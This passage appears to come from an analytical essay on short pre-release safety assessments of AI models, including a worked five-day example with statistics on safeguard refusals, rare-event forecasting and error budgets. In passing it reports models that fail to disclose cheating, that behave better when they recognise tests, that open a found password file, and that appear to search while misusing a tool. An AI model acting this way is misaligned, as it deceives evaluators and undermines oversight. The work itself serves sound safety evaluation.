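The model may also change after the test. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists past assessments of an early version of Opus 4, a near-final GPT-5.4 and a "representative final checkpoint" of GPT-5.5. The IPC gives each finding an end date, and AI assessors could easily copy this practice because a developer knows exactly when it retrained a model, while nobody can say exactly when conditions in a district changed. Assessors could state which version a finding covers and let the finding lapse when the developer changes that version, unless someone repeats the main tests.

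The comparison fails more seriously for open-weight models. Staged reassessment depends on later findings still being able to change the decision, as when an agency redirects its trucks. Released weights cannot be recalled, so a second assessment can only warn people. Safeguards that pass a test may not last either. AISI reported in October that filtering training data was an effective safeguard for open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo it.

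For these releases, all the stages have to come before the weights are released. Moonshot ran K3 on its own servers for 11 days before it released the weights, and a longer interval would leave time for a second assessment. The case for tolerating over-triage is also strongest for these releases.

### What AI testers can do that field teams can't

AI testers can restart a model from the same point thousands of times, whereas field teams cannot return a village to its state before their first visit. Testers can also search a model's records on a scale unknown in fieldwork. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the second search covered about 3,400 times as many transcripts as the first, which is like following a nutrition survey of 200 children with one of 680,000.

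Much of the humanitarian advice about saving travel and staff time therefore matters less, though one idea has already carried over. AISI has released a tool called optstop that, like the sequential malnutrition surveys, keeps testing while the result is uncertain and stops once it is precise or stable enough.

Repeating a test doesn't remove the problem of clustering, and it reproduces any fault in the task. If a task has a loophole, more runs will make the wrong answer look more precise. UK AISI found that models did not reliably disclose cheating when asked. Some tests are also too dangerous to repeat freely, as AISI found when it had to pause its own tests.

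### Whether quick assessments do more harm than good

Someone could accept every lesson so far and still conclude that evaluators should refuse five-day assessments. A quick assessment lets the company say in its system card that outside experts tested the model, and many readers will take that to mean the model is safe. Evaluators who produce something useful in five days also weaken their case for getting twenty.

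Even a carefully worded finding can miss risk that builds up over successive releases. Apollo Research reported that it found no evidence of substantially higher risk from GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol than from the models it compared them with. The wording is honest, but the claim is relative. If each new model were 10% riskier than the last and no comparison could detect the increase, every report would be reassuring, yet the risk after ten releases would be about 2.6 times as high.

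The argument for rapid assessment is that people will make the decision anyway. Agencies launched the Typhoon Haiyan appeal after four days, with hardly any field data. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 although Apollo had declined to assess it formally. If AISI and CAISI had refused to test K3 in a week, defenders would have had no government assessment before the weights came out.

Advice from INESIA, France's institute for AI evaluation, partly answers the objection. As summarised in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it says that evaluators with limited resources should first establish which decision their work will inform and what results would change the next step. They should then start with light tests, go deeper where these give a signal, and state the limits of what they did. The first step is the most useful because it gives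 evaluators a reason to decline an assessment that would provide little except reassurance, since no result could change the company's plans.

But the reply assumes that the deadline is fixed, and this is where the comparison with disasters is most misleading. Aid agencies accept "good enough" information because people may die while they wait for better. A company chooses its own launch date and can move it, which an aid agency responding to a storm cannot do. AISI and CAISI did face a real deadline with K3, since neither could make Moonshot wait, but Anthropic chose its own 24-hour deadline. A company that cites humanitarian practice to justify a short test should have to say what harm waiting another week would do.

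## A five-day assessment worked through with numbers

Suppose a company puts a new model online on a Monday and plans to publish its weights a week later. Outside evaluators have five days to advise on the release, which leaves the company two days to act. No agency or company uses this example as a standard, and its thresholds are arbitrary.

The evaluators can send the model requests and read its answers, with up to 50 runs at once. Before they start, the company agrees in writing to postpone releasing the weights if they find certain results. Without that agreement, the evaluators could only warn defenders, as AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3.

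| Day | Work | Result that would change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incident records, earlier models' results, a replay of public conversations | A confirmed attack by this model on a real system: postpone the weights at once |
| 1–2 | Prepared tests of safeguards, behaviour and hacking | Fewer than 13 refusals in 19 attempts: tighten the online service. A serious unauthorised action, or 12 of 40 hacking tasks solved: postpone the weights |
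| 3–4 | Follow-up of the worst signals | The same limits, now with a larger computing budget |
| 5 | A graded finding | Hacking or biology not assessed: postpone the weights |

### Day 0: evidence that already exists

Results from earlier models can shorten the new tests. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on the subject and reports that on several widely used benchmarks, fewer than a fifth of the questions gave results close to those of the full set. Another method picks each question based on the model's previous answers. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) used this method to estimate a model's ability from an average of 58 out of 2,815 medical questions.

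Ling and colleagues warn that past results may be less useful for choosing questions when the new model is much stronger than the models that produced them. Choosing questions at random can then work about as well. Evaluators most need to assess a model accurately when it is that far ahead, so in the example they shorten the tests of general knowledge and run all 40 hacking tasks.

They also replay old conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next answer. They used the share of bad answers to forecast how often the model would misbehave after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as an addition to targeted tests and red-teaming.

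Most of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst was too low by a factor of 21. The researchers expected the model to use the browser as a calculator, while appearing to search the web, 1.7 times in 100,000 answers, but it did so 35.2 times. They attribute most of that error to differences between the replay and the real service.

Outsiders without access to a company's private conversations can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues' forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. OpenAI reports that 95% of WildChat forecasts fell within 1.04 orders of magnitude (a factor of 11) of the real rate. A forecast of 10 bad answers in 100,000 is therefore compatible with a real rate of anything from about 1 to 110. That is too imprecise to certify a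 model, but it can show evaluators where to look first. At half a minute per answer, 100,000 conversations take about 17 hours and fit into day 0.

The replay also reduces evaluation awareness. When the researchers asked a model to pick out tests, it flagged 5.1% of the replayed conversations, 5.4% of the real ones and at least 98.9% of the records from traditional tests.

### Days 1 and 2: the prepared tests

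The safeguard test uses the 19-child vaccination rule. The evaluators make 19 different harmful requests and count refusals. A safeguard that refuses 80% of such requests can be left until later, but one that refuses only 50% needs repair now. The evaluators leave the safeguard until later if it refuses at least 13 of the 19 requests. The chance of repairing an 80% safeguard now and the chance of leaving a 50% safeguard until later are again both below 10%.

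In the example the model refuses 15, so the safeguard passes. This rules out only frequent failures. If a safeguard refuses 80% of attempts, someone who makes ten independent attempts has an 89% chance of getting through at least once. The result also doesn't apply to anyone who has the model's weights, since they can remove the safeguards.

The evaluators may stop early once 13 refusals or 7 harmful answers make the verdict certain, but not merely because the results look good. If they checked after five attempts and passed any safeguard with four or five refusals, a safeguard that refuses only half of all requests would pass 19% of the time at that check alone. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) makes the same point about teams that watch a dashboard and stop as soon as the results look good, and tests a rule that allows for constant checking. In 8,000 simulated series of results from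 a system exactly at the limit, the rule wrongly certified the system no more than 4.7% of the time, against a permitted 5%.

To test behaviour, the evaluators give the model office tasks and look for serious unauthorised actions, such as using a password it found by accident. Each run takes about an hour. The table shows what they could conclude if they found no such actions in any run and the runs were independent.

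| Clean runs | Time at 50 runs an hour | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6 hours | 0.99% | 3% |
| 2,300 | 46 hours | 0.13% | 21% |
| 29,956 | 25 days | 0.01% | 95% |

After six hours the evaluators can say that the rate is probably below 1%. By the end of day 2 they have 2,300 clean runs, but they would still have had about an 80% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs. This limit is partly the company's choice, because allowing 650 runs at once would shorten the 25 days to two.

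*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same sample sizes and shows how little a clean result says about rare harm. If a model's harm rate is either 0.1% or half that, finding no harmful answers in 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77. Finding one multiplies them by 1.54, which isn't much either. If the rate is either 1% or half that, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer, because at 1% the evaluators should have seen about five.

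### Why repeated versions of one scenario count for less

Writing 2,300 separate scenarios in a week is impractical, so the evaluators in the example wrote 115 and ran each one 20 times. If a scenario never leads the model to look for a password, the twentieth run adds almost no information to the first.

Two measured cases show how much correlation between answers can reduce the effective sample size. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 2,400 answers to 120 prompts, 20 to each, and found a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. By the design-effect formula, the 2,400 answers carried as much information as about 407 independent ones. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, about 45 questions were based on each rule. A model that got one right usually got the whole group right, so some 5,200 questions carried as much information as about 130 independent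 ones.

With the first of these correlations, the evaluators' 2,300 runs count as only about 390 independent runs, and the upper bound rises from 0.13% to about 0.8%. This correction is rough. Kaur recommends a model that represents the clusters directly, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that only a method of that kind gave reliable intervals at every sample size tested. The true correlation for password theft could also be higher or lower, and it can't be estimated from clean results.

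Rewording a request helps more than repeating it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a model rephrase harmful requests without trying to trick the model being tested, and some of the new versions were thousands of times more likely to get a harmful answer. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimates for a single prompt changed little after 20 to 50 repeats. Stopping there is sensible when measuring ordinary failure rates, but it would miss rare failures. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to the small model Llama-3.1-8B, which answered 1.6% of them harmfully on a single try and 74% harmfully at least once in 10,000 tries each.

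### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate the risk in a large deployment from a small test. They measure how likely each prompt is to produce the harmful output, even when the model nearly always refuses. They then extrapolate from how this probability rises among the worst prompts to the scale of the deployment.

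Suppose the evaluators test 1,000 prompts. Each of the worst 1% has a probability p of at least 0.1% of working, and the single worst has a probability of 1%. The method extrapolates −ln p, which falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, as prompts become ten times rarer. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold step, it reaches 3.07 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 2.05 for the worst in 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of 4.6% and 13%. Someone who tries 100,000 prompts should therefore expect to find one that works about one time in eight, although no prompt in the test worked more than one time in a hundred.

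Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten worst prompts instead of two points. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. The larger sets were at most a thousand times the size of the test set and came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their methods when one fails.

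The method also needs an efficient way to measure small probabilities. The researchers mostly got them from the probabilities the model assigns to words, which many outside evaluators can't see. Without that access, measuring a probability of 0.1% on each of 1,000 prompts takes millions of answers. That rules out the method for hour-long tasks and makes it only a rough guide for short answers.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) address a narrower problem that is better suited to a short test. They used 100 attempts at each harmful request to forecast how many requests would succeed within 1,000 attempts, and their forecasts were much more accurate than those of a simple baseline. They assume that success rates follow a particular distribution across requests and that the attacker keeps using the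 same method.

Angell and colleagues avoid the need for huge samples by altering the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, then correcting for the change. If the real model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the altered one gives it once in ten, each harmful answer from the altered model counts as a thousandth of one. In 500 answers the evaluators would find about 50 harmful ones, which count as 0.05 in total, and 0.05 divided by 500 is one in 10,000. The method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing. But altering a model requires its weights, so unless the company shares them early, the evaluators in the example can start only when the weights are public and the decision has been made.

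Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, work with the unaltered model and repeatedly shift effort to the partial answers that seem most likely to turn harmful. Their method may suit evaluators who can make a model continue a partial answer. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Direct sampling is infeasible in that range, and no one should claim that a five-day test of an agent covers it.

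### Days 3 and 4: following the worst signals

By the end of day 2 the evaluators have two leads. The model solved 7 of the 40 hacking tasks, below the limit of 12, but its score was still rising when the runs reached their token cap. In one office task it opened a file of passwords but did not use them.

Research supports concentrating on leads like these when the budget is small. With a budget of 50, programs in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) that chose each test from earlier results achieved 66–86% of what a perfect choice would have. Choosing carefully made little difference with a budget of 700. The evidence comes from one simulated airline-service agent and 70 scenarios, so it may not carry over to hacking. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies the closely related choice of which lightly tested prompts to run more times.

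Evaluators can also save time by stopping tests once the results have settled. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tried AISI's tool optstop on nine tests of about 2,000 trials each. It would have cut 57–97% of the trials and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 percentage points. The tool is more cautious when the success rate is below 1%, since a single success may then reveal a dangerous ability. None of the nine tests had a rate that low, though Pilditch checked this feature separately. By default the tool aims for a precision of about 2.5 percentage points either way, which is enough for a hacking score but far too coarse for a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs. It also assumes the tasks come in random order, so evaluators shouldn't apply it to tests they chose because of earlier results.

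Evaluators can also make good use of these two days by bringing in skilled attackers. Kaur counts a whole campaign, in which an expert adapts each request to the last answer, as one trial. Suppose, using invented rates, that such campaigns succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If dangerous models gave harmful answers to 0.1% of ordinary prompts and acceptable models to half as many, evaluators would need about 4,400 answers, all harmless, for equally strong evidence. If campaigns succeeded against every model, a success would not help evaluators tell dangerous models from acceptable ones.

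In the example, the evaluators rerun the hacking tasks with ten times the token budget, and the model solves 13. They write 30 variants of the password scenario and run each ten times without seeing a theft. One of two expert campaigns gets past the safeguards.

### Day 5: the finding

The evaluators borrow the idea of evidence grades from famine classification and add a date for each review.

| Subject | Finding | Evidence | Main gap | Next review |
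|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 13 of 40 tasks solved, above the limit of 12 | Reasonable | Score still rising | Day 12, with a larger budget |
| Unauthorised actions | None seen, but the rate could be 0.8% | Weak | Only 115 scenarios in the main test | Day 30, from records of real use |
| Online safeguards | Refuse most simple requests, but one expert got through | Reasonable | Two campaigns | When the company changes them |
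| Biology | Not assessed | None | No specialist available | Before any release of the weights |

The hacking score is now above the agreed threshold, so the company postpones releasing the weights and keeps the model online with tighter limits. On day 2 the score was still below the threshold. If the evaluators had spent days 3 and 4 on more office tasks, they would have had narrower intervals but wrongly concluded that the model was below the hacking threshold.

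Even without the hacking result, the gap in biology testing would have postponed the release of the weights. A company could fairly object that this lets evaluators delay any release by leaving something untested. The company and the evaluators can limit that risk by listing the required subjects beforehand and making sure specialists are available.

### An error budget for 20 releases

To judge whether the thresholds are sensible, the evaluators need to consider a series of releases rather than a single assessment. Suppose that 2 of the next 20 models are dangerous and that the evaluators can choose between two versions of their five-day test. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models a test flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones it passes.

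| Average over 20 releases | Cautious test: sensitivity 95%, specificity 70% | Lenient test: sensitivity 70%, specificity 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models missed | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| Models sent for deeper testing | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Chance of missing at least one dangerous model | 10% | 51% |

The cautious test sends five more models for deeper testing and prevents half a miss, or ten deeper tests for each miss prevented. If a deeper test occupies a team for four weeks, preventing one miss takes 40 weeks of a team's work. That seems worthwhile for open weights that could help someone attack hospitals, but it may be too much for a hosted model that the company can withdraw the same afternoon.

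Whether the evaluators can use the cautious test also depends on how long deeper testing takes. With 20 releases a year and one team, the cautious test creates 29 weeks of deeper testing if each model that needs it takes four weeks. If each takes eight weeks, the total is 58 weeks, more than the team has in a year, and dangerous models start waiting behind harmless ones. The evaluators would then have to hire a second team, find a quicker deep test or accept more misses.

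The calculation depends on how many models are dangerous, which nobody knows. If only one in 20 is, the cautious test still sends five more models for deeper testing but prevents only a quarter of a miss on average, so preventing one miss takes 20 extra deeper tests instead of 10. The calculation also assumes the deeper test is always right.

A real test's sensitivity is also hard to establish. Kaur recommends trying the test on models known to have the dangerous ability. If evaluators had 20 such models and caught 19, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity would run from 75% to 99.9%. They could not rule out that their cautious test missed nearly as large a share of dangerous models as the lenient one.

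### Where the example's assumptions break

The upper bounds apply only to the tasks the evaluators ran. Kaur points out that a clean result sets no limit on harm in real use unless there is some reason to think the tasks resemble real use. In each of two popular sets of harmful prompts, the prompts were much more similar to one another than to a sample of real conversations. Those conversations came from ordinary users, however, and real attackers' requests may be closer to the test prompts.

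Evaluation awareness would weaken the bounds further. If the model recognised 90% of the office tasks as tests and behaved well in those regardless of its usual behaviour, only a tenth of the runs would be informative. Together with the repeated scenarios, that would leave the equivalent of about 39 independent runs and raise the upper bound on unauthorised actions from 0.8% to about 7%.

The example also treats the model as finished, although other people could make it better at hacking once they have the weights.

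Finally, the review on day 30 relies on records of real use. If people start a million runs a day on the company's servers, a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs will happen about 100 times on the first day, and a decent monitor should catch some of them. There are no such records for copies that people run on their own machines.
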